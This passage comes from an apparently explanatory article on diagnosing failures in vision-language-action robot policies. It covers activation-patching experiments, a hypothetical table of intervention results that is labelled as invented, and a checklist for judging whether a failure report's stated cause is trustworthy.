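| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% |

The recorded activations restored 88% of the lost success on Goal and 69% on Object. The gain on Spatial was not statistically significant. Since the researchers replaced activations throughout the backbone, this could have restored more than the missing goal. A narrower version replaced only the activations at the instruction's token positions. It restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. It had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone pathway.

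This is good evidence that those four policies act on the goal encoded at the instruction. However, the researchers knew the cause because they had removed the instruction, while a failure report has to identify a cause that nobody introduced on purpose.

In simulation, an engineer could test the report on the bowl by restoring the state from shortly before the gripper closed, as Rogers and colleagues did to estimate the chance of success. The engineer would then run the policy from that point many times with different corrections. The results below are invented.

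| Change after the restart | Bowl grasped |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 |
| Random change of the same size | 3 of 20 |
| Bowl's position in the activations set to its true position | 3 of 20 |
| Closing decision held off in the activations until the hand reaches the bowl | 17 of 20 |

These results would support the report that the policy had the right position but closed the gripper too early. If the policy had the wrong position instead, the result in the third row should improve. The result in the fourth should not, because the hand would go to the wrong place however long the gripper stayed open.

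The engineer would have to make the change in the activations, not the gripper's motor. Holding the gripper open by force would also save the grasp, but it would show only that the timing was wrong, which the video might already suggest. Even if changing the activations worked, it would not explain why the decision to close came early.

Methods for recovering from failures could provide such tests as a by-product. Ahmed and colleagues cite *ProbeAct* (2026), which uses probes to guide a VLA's recovery without retraining it. But recovery alone doesn't confirm a diagnosis. A robot that backs away from the bowl and tries again may succeed whatever went wrong the first time. To use recovery as a repair test, researchers would have to compare corrections based on the stated cause with equally large corrections based on a different cause.

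### A checklist for judging a report

Before acting on a failure report, an engineer can check five things:

1. **Held-out names.** Each named feature or probe should be accurate on attempts that nobody used to choose its name or train it, including failed grasps. If the explanation depends on a feature being off, its recall matters too.
2. **Controls.** Random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the policy should do clearly worse at reading the concept. In an intervention, changes of the same size to other features should not produce the same behaviour.
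3. **A causal test in the same policy.** Someone should have changed the named state or decision in the policy that failed and seen the robot respond as the name predicts. Without this, the report can describe what the policy represented but should not use the word "because".
4. **A repair test.** Correcting the stated cause should prevent the failure more often than correcting a rival cause or making a random change.
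5. **A stated error rate.** The report should give the share of similar reports that were right for this policy and task, and how the researchers checked them. For MIND's notes on OpenVLA, that would be 15 of 48 for the type of failure, and unknown for the cause inside the policy.
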